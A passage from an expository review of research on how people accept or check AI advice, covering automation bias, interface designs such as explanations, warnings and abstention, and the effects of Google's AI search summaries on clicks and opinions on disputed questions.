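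The stakes seem to matter less reliably, since payment had only a modest effect in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The formula also doesn't describe everything people do. For Skitka's students, d was 1 and c was only a glance at a gauge, yet they followed most of the wrong prompts. The joystick task may have made even a glance feel like too much effort, or they may never have considered whether to check.

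There is little direct evidence that people check faster answers less. Tan and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up. Twelve participants said delays had changed how they worked, for example by making them put more into each request or double-check the output. Seven of them were in the 20-second group, but only people who had noticed a delay answered that question, and far more people noticed one at 20 seconds. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue that waiting can help people judge an algorithm, which fits the idea that a pause gives them time to form their own view. But Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often.

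### Second-guessing a source that is usually right

Users often check an answer only by thinking about whether it sounds right. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a theoretical analysis from the years of expert systems, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) show that this can be worse than not thinking about the advice at all.

In one example, a decision aid is right 70% of the time and its user is right 60% of the time on her own. She knows the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but she can't tell the good ones from the bad. When she rejects one, she has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%, or 55%, which is lower than either she or the aid would achieve alone.

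She falls below both sources because she loses time. Without that loss, mixing the two at random would give a result somewhere between them. The table shows this for an aid that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time. In every row except the fourth, she is still right 65% of the time after rejecting advice.

| How she uses the aid | Her accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores it always | 65% |
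| Accepts it always | 80% |
| Accepts half its advice at random | 72.5% |
| Accepts half at random, and is right only 45% of the time after rejecting advice | 62.5% |
| Accepts 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice | 79.6% |
| Accepts 90% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice | 85% |

If she accepts half the advice at random, she does worse than she would alone only if she is right less than 50% of the time when she rejects it. But accepting at random is still worse than accepting everything, because each rejection replaces an answer that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 65% chance. Lehner and colleagues conclude that a user who can't tell when an aid is likely to be wrong should either routinely accept its advice or routinely ignore it; with these figures, she should accept it.

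More surprisingly, the person in the fifth row does slightly worse than if she had accepted everything, even though she can spot some bad advice. She rejects 40% of the bad advice and only 20% of the good, but good advice is four times as common, so she still rejects a lot of it. To do better than accepting everything, she would have to be more than 2.15 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, or more than ten times as likely if the aid were right 95% of the time. As chatbots improve, a vague sense that an answer is wrong becomes a worse reason to overrule them.

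Even being good at telling right advice from wrong may not be enough if the person and the aid tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose she is still right 65% of the time, but only on questions that the aid also gets right. In the last row of the table, her accuracy then falls from 85% to 78.5%, because whenever she correctly rejects bad advice, she replaces it with another wrong answer. Lehner and colleagues say that such overlap usually has a small effect, but their comparison also changes how well the user does after rejecting advice. If the user is right 60% of the time in both cases, overlap lowers the accuracy in their example from 74% to 67%, which is below the aid's 70%. There was a good deal of overlap in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because the chatbot's wrong answers to the puzzles were the ones people found tempting anyway.

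Checking an answer against a reliable reference still helps. Someone who looks up the registration deadline can reject nearly all wrong answers and keep nearly all right ones, which puts her far above the last row. Lehner and colleagues also describe ways to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones that take less effort. In an earlier study by Lehner and Zirk, users performed much better when they had even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked. A chatbot user might similarly learn that the chatbot is unreliable on obscure details, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film, and doubt only those answers.

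On a contested question, nobody can measure the voter's accuracy or the chatbot's, so she can't use the analysis to decide whether to accept the chatbot's verdicts or ignore them. But Lehner and colleagues point out that a person can use an aid as a source of information and ignore its recommendation. The voter could take the arguments and trial results from the chatbot's four paragraphs, check the results that matter most and disregard the advice to vote yes. This takes more effort than accepting the verdict, and she can't confirm that it led to a better vote.

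### What happens when answers are free

A low price can increase the number of errors people accept even if no one becomes careless. When Tan and colleagues ran their experiment, GPT-4o was the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, so users paid nothing for another answer and spent only their time. If that time is valued at 16 cents a minute, a 2-second wait costs about half a cent.

Suppose a woman has ten important questions a month, and a wrong answer to any of them would cost her $20. She also has 290 minor questions, for which a wrong answer would cost $2. Each minor answer is worth 25 cents to her, allowing for the chance that it is wrong. The adviser is wrong 5% of the time. Checking an answer takes three minutes of her time, worth 48 cents, and catches 90% of errors.

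If answers cost 27 cents each, as they did in Gino's experiment, she asks only the ten important questions a month. Checking each answer has an expected benefit of 90 cents, so she checks them all and accepts a wrong answer about once every 20 months. If answers are free, she asks all 300 questions. Checking a minor answer has an expected benefit of only 9 cents, so she leaves those unchecked and accepts between 14 and 15 wrong answers a month.

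That is nearly 300 times as many errors, even though she made no mistake in deciding what to check. Checking the minor answers would take her more than 14 hours a month, worth about $139, and would prevent about $26 of losses. The free answers also leave her about $72 a month better off. So the number of wrong answers people accept is poor evidence that they are behaving foolishly.

A more accurate chatbot could lead her to accept more wrong answers to important questions. If its error rate fell to 2.5%, checking an important answer would save her an expected 45 cents, slightly less than the check costs, so it would make sense for her to stop checking. She would then accept a wrong answer to an important question about once every four months instead of once every 20 months. Her total costs would still fall, because the time she saved would be worth more than the extra errors would cost her.

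This reasoning works less well when the losses fall on other people. Suppose the fluoride decision is worth $20 to each of 10,000 residents, and one vote has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding it. A voter who thinks only of herself has less than half a cent at stake, so she has no reason to check. If she counts every resident, she has $40 at stake. With the same 5% chance that the chatbot has misreported a decisive trial, and the same 90% chance that checking would catch the error, checking would be worth $1.80 and cost 48 cents.

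Unchecked errors about the vote can also combine to affect a shared result, unlike errors about private matters. If thousands of residents ask the same chatbot and it misreports the same trial, their mistakes will tend to push the vote in one direction, whereas mistakes from many different sources would be more likely to cancel out.

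## How wording and interface change acceptance

A company that runs a chatbot can change how the chatbot presents its answers, though it has little control over how much its users have at stake. The company could add explanations and links, program the chatbot to express doubt or decline some questions, or warn users that it makes mistakes. Some of these changes lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. But people may also accept fewer right answers, in which case they have become more cautious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

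Comparing the following rates for right and wrong advice can distinguish the two. Suppose a warning lowers the rate for right advice from 90% to 80% and the rate for wrong advice from 60% to 50%. The gap is still 30 points, so people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Let a be the share of advice that is right, R the following rate for right advice and W the following rate for wrong advice. When a question has only two possible answers, the share that people get right is

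a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

If the advice is right 75% of the time, lowering both R and W by 10 points reduces the share of right answers by 5 points. If it is right 95% of the time, the share falls by 9 points. General distrust therefore reduces the share of right answers more as chatbots become more accurate.

### Explanations

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which the AI was right 75% of the time, also tested explanations and separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications one at a time.

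| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Each addition made people follow the AI more often but hardly changed the gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Explanations did slightly better than separate verdicts, since they reliably made people follow right advice more often and had no reliable effect on how often people followed wrong advice. But those two effects did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people spot errors.

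Across all four groups, people overrode 28% of the right verdicts and 39% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But to do better than accepting every verdict, they needed to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one.

Showing the separate verdicts influenced people only when the two agreed. It then raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. The agreement should not have reassured anyone, because the AI was right just as often when its verdicts conflicted, and both came from the same model. The fluoride voter could make a similar mistake if she asked a chatbot separately about the dental evidence and the ethics, and treated two favourable answers as independent support.

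Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations didn't help people find errors because they described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even when it is readable and persuasive.

Earlier research also suggests that explanations have little effect. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people followed an AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not detectably change how often they followed it. Mishra and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

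### Tone, length and links

A language model can produce a numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared these estimates with how confident people were in the same answers after reading the model's standard explanations. An estimate is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be right are right. The models' estimates were much better calibrated than people's. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident in the models. The models' estimates therefore contained useful information about when to doubt an answer that the standard explanations did not convey.

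First-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", could reduce people's reliance on a chatbot's answers, according to a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Whether this helps people tell right answers from wrong ones depends on where the doubt appears.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and expresses doubt about 25. People follow 90% of the confident answers and 50% of the doubtful ones. If 15 of the 20 wrong answers are among the doubtful ones, people follow 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. If the chatbot expresses doubt at random, they follow 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. People can therefore get better results while still deferring to the chatbot, without judging the content themselves, if it expresses doubt more often about wrong answers than about right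 ones.

The effect of length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer usually contains more reasons. Length may help explain why the chatbot persuaded more people than human advisers did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which explanations without useful content increased trust, so extra words may increase trust even when they add nothing.

Links to sources are more promising because people can check the answer against them. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations could increase reliance on a chatbot, while sources could help people reject its wrong answers. Both explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

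A link to a source helps only if people open it and notice where the answer differs from the source. When Zheng and colleagues gave people plans with links to the supporting sources, participants opened a source for fewer than half of the plans. Yet 143 of the 180 had said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. In a pilot with 21 people, only one identified a claim that contradicted its source, whereas six identified a plan that broke a stated requirement. A chatbot that misreports a fluoride trial makes the first kind of error, so many voters might miss it even if the answer links to the trial.

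### Questions before the answer

Many chatbots now ask clarifying questions before they answer. These can improve the answer, but the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests they also make people examine it less. Participants planned everyday purchases and outings, such as installing a smart lock, with a list of requirements on the screen. Each person received one sound plan and two that broke a requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and their plans followed those preferences.

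| | Accepted sound plans unchanged | Accepted flawed plans unchanged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| Two questions | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

People who had answered questions accepted more plans of both kinds, and they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because their plans suited them better and gave them fewer reasons to ask for changes. If a participant had a preference on all three parts of a plan, the plan would match all three about half the time with the questions and one time in eight without them.

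But the people who answered questions overlooked errors more often in the parts of the plan they had discussed. They accepted 60% of flawed plans when the error was in one of those parts and 43% when it was elsewhere. Their requests for changes described the error 23% of the time when it was in a part they had discussed and 37% when it was elsewhere. They may have considered a part settled because it followed their own choice, even though it broke a separate requirement.

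A chatbot might similarly ask the fluoride voter how much she values personal consent before advising her, which is reasonable because her vote depends partly on her values. But once its advice reflects her view, she may be less careful about checking its factual claims about consent, such as whether residents could opt out.

### Chatbots that decline to answer

A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong could withhold its advice in those cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding on treatment and found that withholding the AI's wrong predictions undid part of the harm they caused. Clinicians made the right decision 55% of the time when the AI withheld those predictions and 62% of the time without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But they became more likely to leave patients who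 needed treatment untreated. This happened only among clinicians who were new to AI, who may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

When an AI sometimes declines to answer, that can also change how people treat the advice it gives. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One group's AI advised on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

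Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes declined to advise, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was poor, those whose AI always gave advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined to advise, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice. The experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points.

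The experiment can't show whether these people became better at spotting bad advice, because all the advice was sound. The AI also declined at random, so its refusals didn't indicate which questions were difficult. With an unreliable AI, the same increase in acceptance could do harm.

### Making people think first

Designs known as cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance by making people wait or commit to an answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), their experiment concerned decisions about nutrition and included wrong suggestions. However, the designs demanded more effort, and users rated them less favourably.

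The fall in over-reliance does not show whether people also rejected more correct advice, and people given a pause may not use it to check. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, and Zheng and colleagues did the same for each plan. Participants still accepted more than half of the wrong car verdicts and between 39% and 52% of the flawed plans. Neither experiment had a group without the minimum time, so the pause may have helped somewhat.

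Guerlain's study of blood bank technicians offers better evidence for making people do the work first. Technicians who ruled out antibodies themselves made far fewer errors on cases beyond the program's knowledge than those whose program could do it for them, but perhaps more errors on cases the program could handle. If the difference on those cases was not due to chance, doing the work first reduces total errors only when more than about 16% of cases are beyond the program's knowledge.

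The technicians had professional knowledge to draw on. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may only be able to guess, and committing to a guess gives her little to check the advice against. Questions that lead people through the reasoning may help more. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which such questions made people better at recognising flawed claims. Clarifying questions are different because they are used to find out what the user wants, not to test whether the answer makes sense.

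### Warnings about error

The simplest measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments with 616 people. Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from tissue samples containing dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

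The first experiment compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. The other two used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. Only the third included people who never had the AI's help. The table gives error rates for the kind of sample the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate.

| Experiment and group | With the AI on | With the AI off |
|---|---|---|
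| 1: Told that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: Told that 80% of its advice was right | 20% | 13% |
| 1: Told nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings can work. In the first, however, the group told about the 20% error rate reliably outperformed only the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It did not differ reliably from the group told that 80% of the advice was right, so that comparison gives little support to Vicente and Matute's recommendation to emphasise errors over accuracy.

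The third experiment repeated the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 4% for people without AI. The task was so easy that people hardly needed help, and across all 60 samples, those with the AI made errors on roughly 6%, compared with 3% for those without it.

Vicente and Matute find more sign of protection in the warned group after the AI was turned off. At that point, the unwarned group differed reliably from people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

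Where the warnings worked, they seem to have improved people's judgment. In the first experiment, all the groups followed about 98% or 99% of the AI's right labels. The rate for wrong labels was about 70 percentage points lower among people told nothing and 85 points lower among those told about the 20% error rate. The warnings probably helped because participants could see that a label was wrong just by looking at the sample.

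Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough for people to catch all its errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. On average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they still accepted about a third of the wrong labels. A more specific warning might have drawn their attention to the samples with a 60-to-40 mix. Mishra and colleagues cite studies in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong after learning when an AI tended to be accurate or how uncertain it was in a particular case.

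### When the question is disputed

None of these experiments used a contested question. Most of the measures work by prompting people to compare an answer with something more reliable, such as a tissue sample, a list of requirements or a source. The fluoride voter can use a link to find out whether the chatbot reported a trial correctly, but not how much weight that trial deserves against another with the opposite result, or whether preventing tooth decay justifies treating everyone's water.

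Warnings and expressions of doubt have a similar limit. A warning that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong is useful for questions about registration deadlines, but it has no clear meaning for advice on how to vote. The chatbot could instead say that informed people disagree, set out the evidence, and decline to recommend a vote. But the voter might take its refusal to mean that the two sides are equally strong, much as some clinicians may have taken an AI's silence to mean that a patient was well.

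The test of judgment also requires known correct answers, so on a contested question researchers would have to compare how people respond to strong and weak arguments instead. Simple caution may be easier to defend there, since the voter has less reason to think her own judgment is less reliable than the chatbot's answers. But if she distrusts everything it writes, she may also dismiss accurate reports of the evidence and rely on a poorly informed first impression.

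Some samples in the tissue experiments had no right answer because they were exactly half dark and half light. Participants classified these after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified more of them in the direction of its earlier errors than people who had never used it. Warnings made no reliable difference to this tendency in the first two experiments. In the second, 59% of warned participants' classifications matched the direction of the AI's errors, compared with 66% of unwarned participants'. Few people have convictions about coloured cells, so these results may not apply to political questions. But they suggest that an AI's influence can persist where people have nothing to check it against, and that a warning may not remove it.

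People can write down their own answer first even when a question has no agreed answer. A voter who lists her reasons before consulting the chatbot can see which of its arguments are new to her. She may also become more attached to her first view, and none of these experiments measured which effect would be larger.

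## AI summaries at the top of search results

A voter who consults a chatbot has chosen to ask it, so she can write down her own answer first. If she searches Google instead, she may see an AI summary before deciding whether she wants one. Google calls these summaries AI Overviews and usually places them above the ordinary links. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that users can temporarily remove a summary by adding "-AI" to a search or switching to the "Web" tab, but cannot remove summaries permanently.

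An ordinary results page lists websites, with a title and a short extract for each. On a disputed question, the titles may contradict one another, and the reader has to choose which to open. An AI summary combines material from several websites into one text, so the reader can get an answer without choosing. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI results had less varied text than ordinary results on every kind of topic studied.

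Summaries link to about nine sources each, by Grossman and colleagues' count, but Google shows only three until the reader asks for more. The ordinary links further down the page mostly lead to different pages. On debate questions, an average of only 24% of the pages that appeared in either the summary's sources or the ordinary links appeared in both. So a reader who opens the ordinary links may learn more about the subject, but she usually isn't checking whether the summary reported its sources correctly.

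Unlike the early diagnostic programs, a summary takes no effort to consult. In the film-question experiments, showing people an answer they hadn't asked for almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. But searchers can scroll past a summary. Its influence depends on how often Google shows one and what people do when they see it.

### How often disputed questions get a summary

In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 searches on Google. Among the 5,000 that best represented what real users type, 51.5% produced an AI summary. They also asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for, and 93.8% of these searches produced a summary. However, these questions are mostly factual, so the figure doesn't measure how often disputed political questions produce one.

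A separate set of 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, is more relevant. Grossman and colleagues report that Google often produced AI summaries for these debate questions, and that 33.4% of the summaries for this set opened with a yes or a no. Google gave such answers, for example, on whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming and whether to reform immigration laws.

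A summary's opening words are a rough measure of whether it takes sides, since it may open with "yes" and present the opposing case further down, or open neutrally and still favour a side. But Gemini, Google's chatbot, opened with a yes or a no in only 5.6% of its responses. Google builds its summaries with a similar model, so direct verdicts are probably not inevitable with this technology.

Other searches produce far fewer summaries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found summaries on 13.7% of them, and 7.5% of those about politics. More than half of the searches were about sports, and most were short phrases. Searches phrased as questions produced a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest.

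Wording probably accounts for only part of that gap. When Grossman and colleagues turned 1,000 factual questions into keywords, the share with summaries fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Questions also tend to ask for explanations, while many trending phrases are just names of teams or celebrities. The low rate for politics could reflect caution at Google or the kind of political phrase that trends. A voter who asks whether her town should fluoridate its water has a higher than 7.5% chance of getting a summary.

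These rates can change quickly. Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025, and the share with a summary rose from 42% to 67% in the United States. For searches about Covid, it rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. Changes in what people ask cannot explain either increase, because the searches were identical. Aral and colleagues link the Covid figure to a January 2025 executive order that ended federal efforts against online misinformation, and say the change happened almost overnight, but two measurements a year apart can't show when or why Google changed its practice.

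Google can also produce a summary and then withhold it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a study of searches about pregnancy and baby care, found that the code of some results pages contained summaries that users could not see.

### Claims that the sources do not support

A reader who opens no links depends on the summary to report its sources correctly. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to divide the summaries they collected into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims, or about 1.4 per summary, were unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% contradicted a source or concerned a point on which the sources conflicted. The remaining unsupported claims, 7.0% of the total, did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, so some may be true.

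A row of links can make a claim look better supported than it is. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The summary named Paul and cited several sources, but only one, a post from a satirical sports account, claimed he had won.

Better sources might not solve this problem. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found almost no relationship between how credible a summary's sources were and how accurately it reported them. Researchers also disagree about how credible the sources are. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery rated the cited websites as more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, while Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources among the AI results. The two teams used different searches and ratings, so both could be right about the searches they studied.

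### Searches that end without a click

The best evidence on whether summaries discourage people from opening websites comes from a field experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, it also removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as usual. The rest were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

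The table covers searches for which Google produced a summary, whether or not the participant saw it. It includes clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements. The figures are from the April 2026 draft.

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, summary at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

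In a later article on the research, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that produced no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. The effect appeared only when the summary was at the top of the page. But Google decided where to put each summary, so people may have been searching for different kinds of things when it appeared lower down.

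Like other logs of what people open, click records are weak evidence of whether searchers deferred to a summary or checked it. A searcher who opens nothing may have believed the summary, known the answer already or given up. More than half of the searches ended without a click even when the summary was hidden. The April draft also does not separate disputed questions from the rest.

In about 18 of every 100 searches in the table's second row, however, the summary seems to have replaced a visit to any website. Whatever those people went on to believe, they could not check the summary for errors or missing objections by reading the sources.

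People who were comfortable using AI tools made about 0.28 fewer clicks per search when they saw a summary, compared with 0.15 fewer among everyone else. Those comfortable with AI tools may have relied on summaries more, or been better at getting what they needed from them. Stated trust in AI made no reliable difference.

In a survey at the end of the study, the two groups gave almost identical ratings of their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they could find things. Hiding the summaries should have lowered these ratings if summaries saved people a lot of trouble. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries divert visitors from websites without measurably improving search. The survey may have missed a small benefit, because it asked about searching in general and only about 42% of searches produced a summary. Over 95% of participants either noticed no change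 to the page or weren't sure.

Participants in AI Mode made fewer clicks per search than ordinary Google users (0.36 compared with 0.52) and were less satisfied. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained were not a fair sample.

### Whether summaries change opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on four disputed health topics: fluoridation, raw milk, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified foods. Each of 2,004 American adults looked at a mock results page on one topic, with 12 results in random order. Four results emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. For most participants, the page also had a summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

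Participants then rated the practice, how likely they were to adopt it, and a policy that would restrict it. The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of people who saw no summary, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). All the differences are toward the summary's position.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
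| Intention to adopt the practice | 0.09 (not reliable) | 0.21 |
| View of the policy | 0.04 (not reliable) | 0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group that saw no summary to about its 60th percentile. On the six-point attitude scale, it was a little under 0.4 points. The change is modest, but it followed a single look at one page, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes.

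Summaries of harms seem to have affected intentions and policy views more than summaries of benefits did. But the difference between the two effects was not reliable, so the experiment does not establish that warnings are more persuasive.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the headlines and extracts already on the page. Attitudes rose or fell depending on which half of that information the summary repeated. This could be an effect of emphasis but not of new evidence, since the summaries added no information. People with a summary had more to read but spent no more time on the page than people without one, so they may have paid less attention to the links.

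The experiment does not show whether people deferred to the AI or were convinced by the arguments, because Xu and colleagues did not test the same text under a human editor's name.

Summaries changed attitudes slightly more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle of the results. Half were placed in each position. The averages imply a shift of about 0.5 points for summaries at the top and about 0.3 for those in the middle. Placement had no reliable effect on intentions or policy views. Xu and colleagues attribute its effect on attitudes to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives.

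Summaries of benefits changed attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about the topic and among those who trusted AI more. Summaries of harms changed attitudes by about the same amount regardless of familiarity or trust, but they had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page may have affected both ratings.

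In ordinary use, the effect could be smaller or larger. Participants had not chosen the topic, could not open the links and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. The researchers had also told GPT-4o to write one-sided summaries, whereas many real ones present both sides. The links on the mock page, however, showed both sides, so a real searcher who reads only the summary might see less disagreement than the participants did.

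### Trust in AI search

AI summaries can influence people who don't think especially highly of them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigration takes jobs from citizens. Some participants believed AI had written the answers, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Those who thought the text came from AI trusted it less on average, but this difference did not hold up in one of the statistical checks. They were also less willing to share it with a friend, and that result held up.

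Li and Aral also tested features that a search company might add to its summaries. Citations increased trust equally whether the links were valid, broken or invented, so people were evidently responding more to the presence of citations than to what was behind them. But people who saw citations did click more and spend longer on the results.

Citations had less effect on the most disputed questions. Five of the nine questions concerned policy debates, and citations reliably increased trust on only one of those five, whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime. They made no reliable difference on gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare. People may have had firmer views on those subjects or doubted that a link could settle them.

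In another version, coloured highlighting showed how certain the AI was about different parts of an answer. This reduced trust even when some of the highlighting indicated high certainty. On the policy debates, the reduction was reliable only for taxes and healthcare. Since participants rated their trust in each answer as a whole, the experiment can't show whether they doubted the right parts. Aral and colleagues nevertheless recommend that search companies highlight uncertainty and mark disputed claims. The fluoride voter would then at least learn that there is a dispute, which they might not learn from a summary that opens with "yes".

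People who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time on them. Trust may have made them less careful, but people who already agreed with an answer would probably both trust it more and read it faster.

### What ranked links already did

Search engines could influence opinions long before they offered AI summaries. In experiments on the search engine manipulation effect, placing links that favoured one candidate near the top of the results shifted undecided voters' preferences towards that candidate. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search results and AI-generated podcasts on controversial topics, cites research on this effect, biased rankings in other debates, autocomplete suggestions, and featured snippets, which are website extracts that Google displays prominently on the results page.

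Rankings have this power because people mostly read what is near the top. Grossman and colleagues cite a finding that over 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first link received 0.12 clicks per search when a summary was visible at the top of the page, and 0.23 when the extension hid it. People who opened the first link were already relying on Google's ranking to choose what to read, usually without knowing how Google had produced it.

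A biased ranking affects which arguments a person reads, but each argument was still published under someone's name, and the next link may lead to a reply. With an AI summary, Google's system also writes the text, so the summary can leave out the reply or include a claim that none of its sources made. A featured snippet falls in between, because Google chooses the extract but the words come from a website.

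The summary may leave the fluoride voter better or worse informed, depending partly on what she would otherwise have read. A summary that set out both sides would give her a fairer picture of the dispute if she would otherwise have opened only the top link and it led to a campaign group. But if she would have opened three links and noticed that they disagreed, even an accurate summary could deprive her of the chance to compare the arguments in their authors' own words.

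## Moral and political questions

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with known answers. People might treat moral and political questions differently, because they have their own values to apply and may doubt that a machine has any. They tell researchers roughly this, but their behaviour is less consistent with it.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, in which people trusted moral advice less from an AI than from a human, even when the advice was identical. Participants were particularly wary of advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, such as sacrificing one person to save several, and they expected AI to favour this kind of advice. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI in future more than with a human.

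Some distrust of AI moral advice may be reasonable. Calling it algorithm aversion assumes that the AI's advice is as good as a human's, but people disagree about what makes moral advice good. Someone who rejects utilitarianism and expects a chatbot to be utilitarian has a sensible reason to doubt its verdicts, however well it argues for them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared how AI advice affects many kinds of decision. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger or deciding how far to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the task with a chatbot before deciding, while others decided without one. On average, the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

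The effect did not differ reliably between tasks with a right answer and tasks that depended on people's preferences, or between moral and non-moral tasks. So people seem to have been about as open to AI advice on questions with no right answer as on questions with one. They may have deferred to the chatbot or learned something from it.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

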